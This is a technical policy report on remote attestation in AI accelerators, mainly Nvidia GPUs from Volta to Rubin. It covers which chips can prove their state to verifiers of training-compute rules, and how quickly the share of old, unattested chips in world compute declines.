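# AI chips that cannot attest, and how fast old and consumer GPUs lose importance

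## What attestation proves and why older chips are a problem

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, firmware and settings. The chip signs with a key that the manufacturer built into it, so someone who doesn't control the machine can check the statement remotely. Cloud customers use attestation to check a rented server before sending it confidential data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed also using it to check whether companies and governments follow rules on how they train AI models.

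Large AI models train on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs). Many accelerators were built without the ability to attest, and others can attest but run with the feature off. An unattested chip is one that, for either reason, gives the checking party no attestation. How long such chips will matter depends on what the rules restrict and on how one measures a chip's importance. A common view is that they will not matter for long, because newer and faster chips will soon outnumber them.

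### Training, inference and the units of compute

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it, by running data through the model and correcting it many times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a large model involves thousands of chips constantly exchanging data. Inference needs far less bandwidth between chips, as Shavit notes, so it runs on a wider range of hardware.

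Legal rules on training often apply only above a training compute threshold, which is a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reports on training above 10²⁶ FLOP, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Such rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

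Dividing a training run's FLOP by a chip's speed gives the time the run would take on one chip. Shavit assumes that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 3,640 days on one H100, or a year on ten. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 320 H100s for a year at full speed, and real runs fall well short of full speed.

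Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e is its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100, where "dense" means without the speed-up some chips get from skipping zeros. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers in Shavit's calculations, so an H100e figure does not translate directly into training time.

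### How a GPU attests

Nvidia publishes only outlines of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the details by intercepting the exchanges between an H100 and its driver, the software a computer uses to control the GPU. The process begins at manufacture, when Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and Nvidia issues a certificate that authenticates it.

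When the GPU starts, it first runs code from read-only memory. That code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, a practice called secure boot. The GPU also measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware changes. It then derives a second key, the attestation key, from these measurements and the secret in its fuses, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

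According to a user's outline on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a party checking the GPU first generates a fresh random number to stop the machine's owner from replaying an old report. The checking software then examines a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.

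The software requests the report itself only after that. The report is signed with the attestation key and holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The software compares these records with reference values from Nvidia, which Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements. If any record doesn't match, the software determines that the GPU is not in the expected state.

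A GPU that passes attestation is a genuine Nvidia product running firmware that Nvidia has approved. The attestation report doesn't cover the work the GPU is doing, so Nvidia pairs attestation with confidential computing, which runs a workload in a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot read and a remote party can verify through attestation. This also requires a CPU with a matching feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts the memory of a virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the combination on a recent generation of chips. The CPU signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch and the GPU signs its own report, which together tie particular software to particular hardware. Encryption protects the links between the CPU and the GPU.

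Without attestation, a remote party has only the operator's word. The operator could run the workload unencrypted while claiming otherwise, alter the code before loading it, or run a different program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that the remote party could not tell any of these from an honest deployment.

The designers of this technology wanted to protect a customer from whoever runs the machine, and they left sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring, out of scope. That is a problem for policing AI training, because a company or state under a training rule owns the machines and has time to take them apart. Shavit accepts that unlimited physical access can defeat attestation. He proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, since most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

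### Why a signed record of one run is not enough

In work on verification, the prover is the party that claims to follow a rule, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Shavit assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant.

Attested chips could let a prover establish a good deal about a run it admits to. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that meter their own activity, for example in clock cycles, and sign the totals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that chips sign certificates showing that a given model came from given code and data, and report that a limited version of this already exists. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer can bind to a finished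 model: the versions of the datasets, the training scripts, settings such as the learning rate, the type of accelerator, and the start and end times. In that scheme, a signature shows that the claims belong to this exact model file, but not that they are true. Attested hardware adds evidence for their truth that a developer's own signature cannot provide.

These are all claims about something that happened. A rule such as "no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without approval" also requires evidence that something did not happen, on any chip the prover has access to. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks, checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared work may take place in a data centre the verifier knows about, where complete logs from attested chips could expose it. It may also take place in a cluster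 the verifier does not know about, and signed records from the declared chips would not reveal it. O'Gara and colleagues warn of selective reporting wherever a verifier cannot tell which devices took part in a run. Shavit similarly points out that if companies published authenticated records of their large training runs, the records would not prove that they had trained nothing else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes, for its section on monitoring chip use, that the verifier has already located the vast majority of AI chips. It still allows for the possibility that violators do forbidden research on a secret cluster and then use a larger, monitored one for the heavy training.

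Shavit's inspection scheme depends on that assumption. Each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. If a prover owns 100,000 chips of H100 speed and carries out a forbidden run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, inspecting about 60 chips a year gives the verifier a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. That is a light burden, but the inspectors draw their sample from a register of known chips, so they will never inspect an unregistered one. They will also find no fingerprint on a chip without the logging firmware. Shavit therefore wants a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner.

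Missing records also mean different things on different chips. If a chip is supposed to log its work and the log is absent, the verifier has grounds for suspicion. Baker and colleagues count switching off an optional secure-boot feature as tampering, and suggest ways to make this detectable. An older chip that never had the feature leaves no signed record whatever it does, so the verifier can't tell from a missing record whether the chip sat idle, served a chatbot or trained a forbidden model.

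### The sunset argument

Shavit briefly raised the problem of older chips when discussing the limits of his proposal. By then, the industry had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. He wrote that these chips' importance "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But he added that unmonitored compute, together with the possibility of less efficient training on non-specialised chips, limits how small a training run a verifier can detect.

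That bound can be calculated. If an actor runs *N* unmonitored chips with peak speed *a* at a fraction *u* of that peak for a time *T*, any training run of up to *N* × *a* × *u* × *T* can escape notice. For example, 10,000 chips of H100 speed running at 40% of peak for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold. Adding new chips elsewhere in the world does not reduce that figure.

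Later work estimated the speed of the decline. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate that an old generation loses its use in frontier development in 2.7 to 3.9 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows two to five years for more secure chips to arrive and saturate the world's stock, but it also lists tracking existing chips among the tasks that must start early. The sunset argument is that unattested chips need no special measures because newer chips will soon make them unimportant. This goes further than any of these sources, and it depends on four premises.

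1. Few new unattested chips are added. The decline cannot properly begin while factories keep enlarging the stock. Nvidia's attestation requires data-centre parts and, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), does not cover a tenant on a consumer card of the Blackwell generation. O'Gara and colleagues report that some buyers have connected large numbers of gaming GPUs for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms. The meaning of "old" also shifts with the demands of the rule. If a treaty needs chips that securely meter their own FLOP, today's newest products belong to the old stock. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such chips and four more for them to spread widely enough.

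2. The old share falls fast. This depends on world compute continuing to grow at something like its recent pace. Petrie and Aarne caution that displacement would take longer if growth slowed, and they are unsure that the trend can outlast 2030, when AI might begin to absorb a significant fraction of electricity production.

3. Share is the right measure. A verifier who wants to see most of the world's AI activity can reasonably think in percentages. For one who has to rule out a single forbidden run, the absolute size of the hidden stock matters more, which is the point of Shavit's lower bound.

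4. The new chips really do attest. A chip has to have the feature, run with it on, and withstand an owner who wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations are robust enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found unencrypted control data that could let an attacker reorder, repeat or drop some commands to the GPU. Flaws in the silicon usually last as long as the chip does, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

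### Three measures of relevance

Much of the disagreement over old chips comes from the word "unimportant", which can refer to at least three different quantities.

One measure is the old chips' share of world compute, which is their total H100e divided by that of all chips still able to run. This share can fall steeply even if every old chip stays in service. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and that older generations tend to make up less than half of the total around four years after their introduction.

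Another measure is use in frontier training runs, which are among the largest of their time by total operations. Baker and colleagues give a reason to care most about this measure. They think it is probably impossible to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach forever, because chips become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. Verification would instead focus on the newest capabilities, so that defenders have time to prepare before those capabilities spread. By this measure, a chip becomes irrelevant once developers stop using it for their largest runs, even if it stays busy with other work. Older chips often do stay busy. Fortune (2025) reported an argument by the research firm Alpine Macro that inference frequently does not need the latest hardware.

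The last measure is whether the old chips that one actor can assemble could reach a fixed training compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, in a tolerable time. Growth in the rest of the world's compute does not affect this measure. The 10,000 chips in the example above would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, even if they were only a thousandth of a world stock of ten million and no frontier developer had any use for them. Lawmakers can change the result by moving the threshold. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that some analysts cited by Ansari recommend for the EU, the same chips would need about 290 days.

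## Which AI chips can attest and which cannot

All three measures require a list of the chips that count as unattested. A chip's age doesn't settle the matter, because attestation also depends on the board that carries the chip, the server around it and a setting that the owner controls. Chips fall into four classes:

- No usable device key. The chip may check its own firmware when it starts, but nobody outside the machine can get a signed statement from it.
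- A key and secure boot, but no confidential computing. The chip, or a companion chip on the same board, can sign a statement about its firmware. It cannot isolate a workload from the machine's operator.
- Confidential computing present but off. The chip could isolate a workload, but its owner runs it in the normal mode.
- Confidential computing on. The chip isolates the workload and signs reports that a remote party can check.

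The manufacturer decides whether a chip has a usable key and whether it can do confidential computing, and the owner decides whether to turn confidential computing on. The number of unattested chips can therefore change even when nobody buys or scraps one.

### Volta and Ampere

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPU generations are, from oldest to newest, Volta (2017), Turing, Ampere (2020), Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia described how their security developed in a 2023 post about the H100, a Hopper chip. Since the V100, the main Volta product, the GPU has authenticated its firmware at start-up, so the owner can trust that nobody has corrupted or altered it. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip to make it skip a check. Nvidia lists attested boot only from Hopper on. A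 V100 can therefore check its own firmware, but it has no usable key for proving anything to an outsider.

The A100, Ampere's main data-centre chip, is harder to classify because Nvidia sold only some A100 boards with the second security chip that firmware attestation requires. Nvidia's product brief for the 80 GB PCIe version, a card that plugs into a standard server slot, lists secure boot, secure firmware upgrades and protection against a return to older firmware as features of the GPU itself (Nvidia, 2022). Firmware attestation depends on the separate chip, the CEC1712, which also authenticates the GPU's stored firmware before letting the GPU start.

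Nvidia's undated customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, cites a "severe supply shortage" of the CEC1712 chip as the reason for offering six products without it as well as with it: the A100 80 GB PCIe, A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2. Nvidia steered customers towards the versions without the chip, which had the shortest delivery times, and expected the GPU's own protections to be enough for most customers. The Lenovo Press product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU* also offers A100s with "w/o CEC" in their names.

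Two A100 cards of the same age and speed can therefore belong to different classes. A card with the CEC1712 has a key and secure boot but no confidential computing, while a card without it has no usable key, like the V100. Nvidia doesn't say how many there are of each. An inspector could tell them apart by the part number on the back of the card or with Nvidia's standard command-line tool. The brief and the notice cover only PCIe cards. They don't establish the status of the SXM version, which large training servers use, or of the A800, a variant of the A100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules.

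Nvidia also tried confidential computing on the A100. Microsoft, a partner in the project, described the feature in 2022 as Ampere Protected Memory. In this mode, the GPU reserved a region of its memory and allowed only authenticated, encrypted traffic in and out. The GPU attested in much the same way as an H100 does today. Microsoft offered the feature on Azure, in virtual machines with up to four A100s, but only as a private preview.

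The feature does not appear to have reached general release. In *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a November 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer asked which other GPUs supported attestation. The reply described Ampere Protected Memory as "more of a proof-of-concept" on the way to Hopper, and attestation as "effectively just Hopper" at that point. In its 2023 post, Nvidia also called the H100 the first GPU to support confidential computing.

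These accounts are hard to reconcile. Microsoft says the A100 contains a hardware root of trust, the protected circuitry that holds a chip's secret key, and that it can support signed reports. According to Nvidia's brief, the A100's internal root of trust does not provide firmware attestation, and Nvidia's 2023 post presents the on-die root of trust as new in Hopper. Perhaps the A100 had the necessary hardware but Nvidia never shipped ordinary customers the firmware to use it. If so, a firmware update might let some A100s attest, although none of these accounts mentions a plan for one.

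### What it takes to switch confidential computing on

Confidential computing became a regular product feature with Hopper. The release notes that Nvidia (2025) published in August list support for the H100 and H200, and for the H800 and H20, two Hopper variants that Nvidia designed for China. They also list the Blackwell B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. But the standard way to run an H100 is with confidential computing off, and an owner who wants it on has to prepare the whole server.

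An H100 can use its confidential computing mode only if the server's CPU supports it too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and recommends AMD's stronger SEV-SNP. Limited access to TDX also held back some early H100 servers. In 2023, Nvidia noted that TDX on Sapphire Rapids, Intel's server processor at the time, was still in early access and open only to select customers.

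The owner then has to change settings in the server's BIOS, the software that starts the machine, as Lenovo Press explains in its guide to confidential computing on Hopper servers. The August 2025 release also requires a minimum GPU firmware version, a recent Linux kernel (6.11 on AMD machines and 6.12 on Intel ones), and Ubuntu 24.04 inside the virtual machine. Nvidia paired the release with version 580 of its data-centre driver.

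The host computer can send the command that sets the mode only after that, and the GPU must restart before the command takes effect. As the GPU restarts, its firmware wipes its memory and turns on a hardware firewall. The driver, which now runs inside the protected virtual machine, opens an encrypted session with the GPU and requests an attestation report. The GPU accepts no work until the attestation software sets a "ready" flag. Users can also set this flag by hand, so a remote party should rely on the signed report, not on whether the GPU is working. Nvidia also provides a developer mode that imitates confidential computing with some protections off, and a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

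An owner can't always switch GPUs to confidential computing mode one at a time. According to Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, the company's design for running confidential workloads in containers (a common way to package software) requires every GPU in a server to be in that mode and belong to the same virtual machine.

A cloud company with suitable processors could do all this as part of ordinary maintenance, but an owner without them would have to replace the processors or the servers. A rule requiring confidential computing on every H100 would therefore cost some owners much more than others.

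A verifier can't fully trust even a chip with confidential computing mode on, because researchers have published physical attacks and Nvidia's design does not try to defend against sophisticated ones.

### What it costs in speed

The mode does not slow the GPU's arithmetic, because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. According to Nvidia's 2023 post, its raw computing speed and memory bandwidth are about the same as in the normal mode. The slowdown comes from moving data between the GPU and the CPU. The CPU blocks the GPU from reading the protected virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and places them in a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts them. In 2023 the CPU's encryption speed limited this traffic to about 4 GB a second. Programs that do a lot of computing on each byte of input slow down very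 little, while programs that constantly feed new data to the GPU may slow down considerably.

Blackwell can avoid the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two standards, TDISP and IDE, that let the GPU join the protected environment and encrypt traffic on the PCIe connection itself. The CPU, the GPU, their software and any switch between them must all support both standards.

Nvidia measured the overall slowdown in 2026 on the HGX B300, an eight-GPU Blackwell system. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives results for Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, at seven levels of load with short and long inputs. Turning the mode on cut the tokens (pieces of text) that each GPU produced per second by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9% over the 14 settings. Only two settings reached the 98% of normal performance given in Nvidia's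 headline. The average loss was 4.9% for short inputs and 2.8% for long ones.

Other users may see larger losses, because developers had adapted two open-source packages used in the test, SGLang and FlashInfer, to the mode. One change lets the software copy results back from the GPU without delaying the next step. Nvidia also ran the comparison case inside a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any loss from moving to one.

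The test covers only inference. In training, data within one server can stay on the GPUs for long stretches, which suits the mode. But a large training run spans many servers that constantly exchange data. Clusters often speed up these exchanges with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing, so with the mode on, traffic between servers has to pass through the CPU. The loss in a frontier training run could therefore be well above 7.5%, though Nvidia gives no figure for training.

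Confidential computing also conflicts with one proposal for verification. The H100 already has performance counters that track metrics such as FLOP and memory use, and Ansari describes adapting them as the cheapest route to chips that meter their own work. But Nvidia disables these counters when confidential computing is on, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. To get both isolation and metering on today's chips, a verifier would need Nvidia to change the firmware so that signed reports could use the counters without exposing customers' data.

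### From one GPU to a whole rack

Verifying training requires attestation that works for many GPUs together. At first, Nvidia generally allowed each protected virtual machine only one GPU. It later added a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one virtual machine controls all eight GPUs in a Hopper server. Nvidia announced the mode's general release with version 12.8 of CUDA, its programming platform. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs.

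According to the August 2025 release notes, Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, which route the NVLink traffic. The mode also cannot replace its encryption keys during operation, so an owner who wants new keys must shut down the virtual machine and start another. This would interrupt a training run that lasts weeks.

Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink itself. Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that protects up to eight Blackwell GPUs and the links between them, but the release notes from the same month still limited each virtual machine to one GPU and described the limit as temporary. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. A reply said an upcoming release would support it, and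 a user later reported working eight-GPU B200 systems with the 590 driver. *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-GPU use for the B200, and Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its container design add the B300.

With Rubin, Nvidia has extended the protected environment to a whole rack. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia calls the NVL72, a system with 72 GPUs, the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", covering the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections. Frontier training runs use thousands of chips, so a verifier would still have to combine attestation reports from many racks and confirm that they all came from the same run.

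### Attestation with the mode off

Some chips can attest without confidential computing. Nvidia's page for its attestation software lists separate requirements for confidential computing and for "general GPU attestation (non-CC)". The general kind needs only a supported GPU, not a protected virtual machine, and covers only the GPU's identity and firmware. It would help a verifier keep a register of chips and notice when one disappeared, but it would not help a prover show that particular code produced a particular model.

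Nvidia uses this general attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for organisations that run large numbers of its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing the software, stressing that use would be optional, and announced the general release in May 2026. The owner installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends data on power use, temperature, errors and activity to Nvidia's cloud service. The service also runs attestation every day or on request and shows the owner whether each GPU passed.

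Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and Rubin. It does not support Ampere. Nvidia's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, confirms that Hopper GPUs get the service without attestation, and that the attestation is for systems with confidential computing off. It isn't clear whether other software could get a report from a Hopper GPU in that mode, because Nvidia's attestation page doesn't list the GPUs it supports for general attestation.

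Nvidia has only partly explained the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report in which an Nvidia representative described Blackwell's attestation features as more advanced than those of Hopper and Ampere. Hopper has a key, since it can attest with confidential computing on, but it seems to lack support for using that key in the normal mode.

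The same article describes a feature for locating chips, which Nvidia planned to offer first on Blackwell. Governments are interested in it because it might reveal GPUs smuggled into countries under export controls. The announcement of the general release mentions location only as "compute zones", which contain servers that an owner has enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. These labels help a cooperative owner organise its equipment, but they are weak evidence of a chip's location if the owner wants to hide it, since the owner could enrol the chip under a false site or never install the software.

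### The chips by class

Nvidia's lists of GPUs that support confidential computing include no GeForce cards, which Nvidia sells mainly to gamers, and no workstation cards from the RTX PRO line. This suggests that a verifier can't get attestation from these cards, consistent with the gap already noted for consumer Blackwell cards. The product line can matter more than the generation. Nvidia lists the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 but not the workstation edition, although both are Blackwell cards.

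The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, also lacks confidential computing. It uses the GB10 chip, which combines a Blackwell GPU with an Arm-based CPU. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a customer asked whether larger chips with this combination, such as the GB200, also lacked the feature, and was told that only the GB10 did. But *Supported Platforms* and the *Release Notes* mention neither the GB200 nor its successor, the GB300. Both use Nvidia's own Grace CPU, and Nertney and Mandakolathur name only Intel and AMD processors as suitable. This uncertainty matters because Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72 GPUs for the largest AI data centres. They may still support general attestation, which Nvidia offers on Blackwell and for Arm-based machines.

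On the newest generation, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that Rubin supports confidential computing, as Hopper and Blackwell do.

Nvidia's classes don't automatically apply to other manufacturers' chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Google remotely verifies that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. The report's summary doesn't specify whether these include the TPU, Google's AI accelerator. In the table, "not checked" leaves open what the manufacturer's own documentation might show, and "not established" means that the Nvidia documents in the last column don't show which class the chip belongs to.

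| Maker, generation and chips | Class | What a verifier can obtain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Volta: V100 | No usable key | Nothing | Nvidia, 2023 post |
| Nvidia Ampere: A100 80 GB PCIe with CEC1712 | Key and secure boot, no confidential computing | Firmware attestation | Nvidia, product brief |
| Nvidia Ampere: A100 80 GB PCIe without CEC1712 | No usable key | Nothing | Nvidia, product brief; Nvidia, customer notice |
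| Nvidia Ampere: A100 SXM, A800 | Not established | Not established | Nvidia's brief covers only the PCIe card |
| Nvidia Hopper: H100, H200, H800, H20 | Confidential computing, off or on | Full attestation with the mode on; none through Fleet Intelligence with it off | Nvidia, release notes; Nvidia, installation guide |
| Nvidia Blackwell: B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Confidential computing, off or on | Full attestation with the mode on; identity and firmware with it off | Nvidia, speed test; Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence |
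| Nvidia Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | Not established | Probably identity and firmware | Nvidia, platform list; Nvidia, attestation software |
| Nvidia Blackwell: GB10 | No confidential computing; key not established | Not established | *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* |
| Nvidia Rubin | Confidential computing, off or on | Full attestation with the mode on; identity and firmware with it off | Nvidia, product page; Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence |
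| Nvidia GeForce; RTX PRO workstation cards | Probably no usable key | Probably nothing | Absent from Nvidia's platform list |
| AMD Instinct | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| Google TPU | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| Amazon Trainium | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| Huawei Ascend | Not checked | Not checked | None |

A chip's age therefore doesn't determine whether it is attested. An A100 from 2021 may be able to attest to its firmware if its board has the CEC1712, while a new gaming card probably can't attest at all. An unattested H100 may become attested after a change of settings. A rule based on launch date would burden some owners unnecessarily and miss some recent chips that a verifier can't check.

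New gaming cards count against the sunset argument's first premise, that few unattested chips are being added. In the argument's favor, much of the Hopper stock could leave the unattested set long before it wears out, if its owners had suitable servers and a reason to accept the drawbacks of turning on confidential computing.

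## How large the old stock is and how fast its share falls

The most detailed public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, which estimates sales by maker, model and quarter. Chipmakers rarely publish these figures. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the estimate starts with the revenue the company reports for AI computing products. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price, which is $10,000 to $15,000 for the A100.

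The one good outside check on Epoch AI's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, which would make the older chips' share look slightly too high.

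### The stock by generation

The table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI generated in January 2026. They run from January 2022 to about the end of October 2025 for Nvidia, with slightly different end dates for other makers.

| Chips | Units sold (millions) | Share of units | H100e (millions) | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere: A100, A800 | 1.02 | 4.9% | 0.32 | 1.8% |
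| Nvidia Hopper: H100, H200, H800, H20 | 5.92 | 28.6% | 4.65 | 25.7% |
| Nvidia Blackwell: B200, B300 | 2.54 | 12.3% | 6.41 | 35.5% |
| Google TPU | 5.66 | 27.4% | 3.10 | 17.2% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 3.50 | 16.9% | 1.88 | 10.4% |
| AMD Instinct | 0.79 | 3.8% | 1.02 | 5.6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 6.0% | 0.71 | 3.9% |
| Total | 20.68 | 100% | 18.08 | 100% |

The Ampere row consists of about 896,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s. Each has a little under a third of an H100's speed, so a million of them amount to 0.32 million H100e.

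The unattested share of the stock depends on what a verifier requires. If it requires confidential computing, the Ampere chips, which are at least 1.8% of the stock, cannot provide it. If most owners of Hopper chips leave confidential computing off, the unattested share rises to about 27%. Chips from other makers are another 37% of the stock, and any that cannot attest would add to that share. If the verifier requires secure metering of FLOP, all 18 million H100e count as old.

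### What the count leaves out

The largest gap in the count of old chips is everything Nvidia sold before 2022, including all the early A100s and nearly all V100s. An earlier Epoch AI series covers those years, measured in 16-bit speed, and puts Ampere chips at a combined 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second at the end of 2021. At about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, that is some 700,000 A100s, or 0.22 million H100e. Volta chips add roughly another 0.11 million H100e if compared with the H100 at 16 bits. Including both would double the old stock to about 0.65 million H100e, or 3.5% of the total.

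That correction may be too large, because the two series differ where they overlap. In the earlier one, Ampere compute grew by the equivalent of about 2.1 million A100s during 2022 and 2023. The January 2026 table shows half that many sold in those two years. At the end of 2024, Ampere made up 21% of Nvidia's total compute in the earlier series, but 7% in the table.

The difference probably comes from how Epoch AI estimated the mix of models. The earlier series took the mix from a database of known computing clusters, which covered around 20% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and assumed that the missing clusters had the same mix. If the database contained too many older clusters, the series would overstate Ampere. The later method relies on what Nvidia told investors about each generation and comes close to Huang's total for Hopper, so it deserves more weight. But Volta and Ampere together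 would come to about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the stock in late 2025, at the earlier series' highest estimate, so a range of 2% to 5% is safer than 1.8%.

Each row is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% intervals for a single chip type is about twice the bottom. For the second quarter of 2022, for example, the A100 interval runs from 173,000 to 294,000. If every Ampere estimate were wrong in the same direction, the row would hold between 0.25 and 0.42 million H100e. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, which have no intervals.

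The table leaves out some products entirely. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's flagship AI chips and treats sales of Nvidia's other data-centre GPUs as zero. By these it mainly means the L40, from 2023, but the same rule excludes smaller Ampere cards such as the A10, A30 and A40. It also leaves out gaming cards, which are numerous enough to need a separate count. The table has no Google chips from before late 2022, nothing from Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024, and nothing from smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq.

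Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped. It considers the effect small because most of the compute ever sold is recent. That assumption is fair for the total but weaker for the Ampere row, whose chips are the oldest, so some of those 0.32 million H100e are presumably gone already.

The table counts chips when they are sold, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. If the other 4 million H100e were all new chips not yet installed in a data centre, Hopper would make up about 29% of the compute in operation.

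### How new chips dilute old ones

A chip generation can lose most of its share of compute without its stock shrinking, as Ampere did. In the earlier Epoch AI series, the total speed of all Ampere chips in service rose slightly between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, from 7.4 to 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Ampere's share of Nvidia's compute still fell from 87% to 21%, because so many Hopper chips were added. The problem described above affects the exact percentages, but not this explanation.

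Hopper's share of all the Nvidia compute in the January 2026 table fell below half in the third quarter of 2025, about three years after the first H100s shipped. Epoch AI had found that older generations typically took four years to fall that far.

Suppose that sales of a generation have ended and that it makes up a share *s*₀ of the world's compute. Each year its owners retire a fraction *r* of what is left, while the world total, after all retirements, grows by a factor *g*. After *t* years its share is:

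*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ × (1 − *r*)ᵗ ÷ *g*ᵗ

The numerator describes the old chips wearing out and the denominator describes dilution. Solving for time gives the number of years until the share falls to some level *s*:

*t* = ln(*s*₀ ÷ *s*) ÷ ln(*g* ÷ (1 − *r*))

If no chip ever retires (*r* = 0) and the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, Hopper's share falls from 25.7% to 10.3% after one year, 4.1% after two and 1.6% after three, and drops below 1% after about three and a half. If the total grows 1.5-fold a year, Hopper's share is 17.1% after one year and 7.6% after three, and it takes eight years to reach 1%. The table gives the years to reach 1% for three possible definitions of the old stock, again with no retirement.

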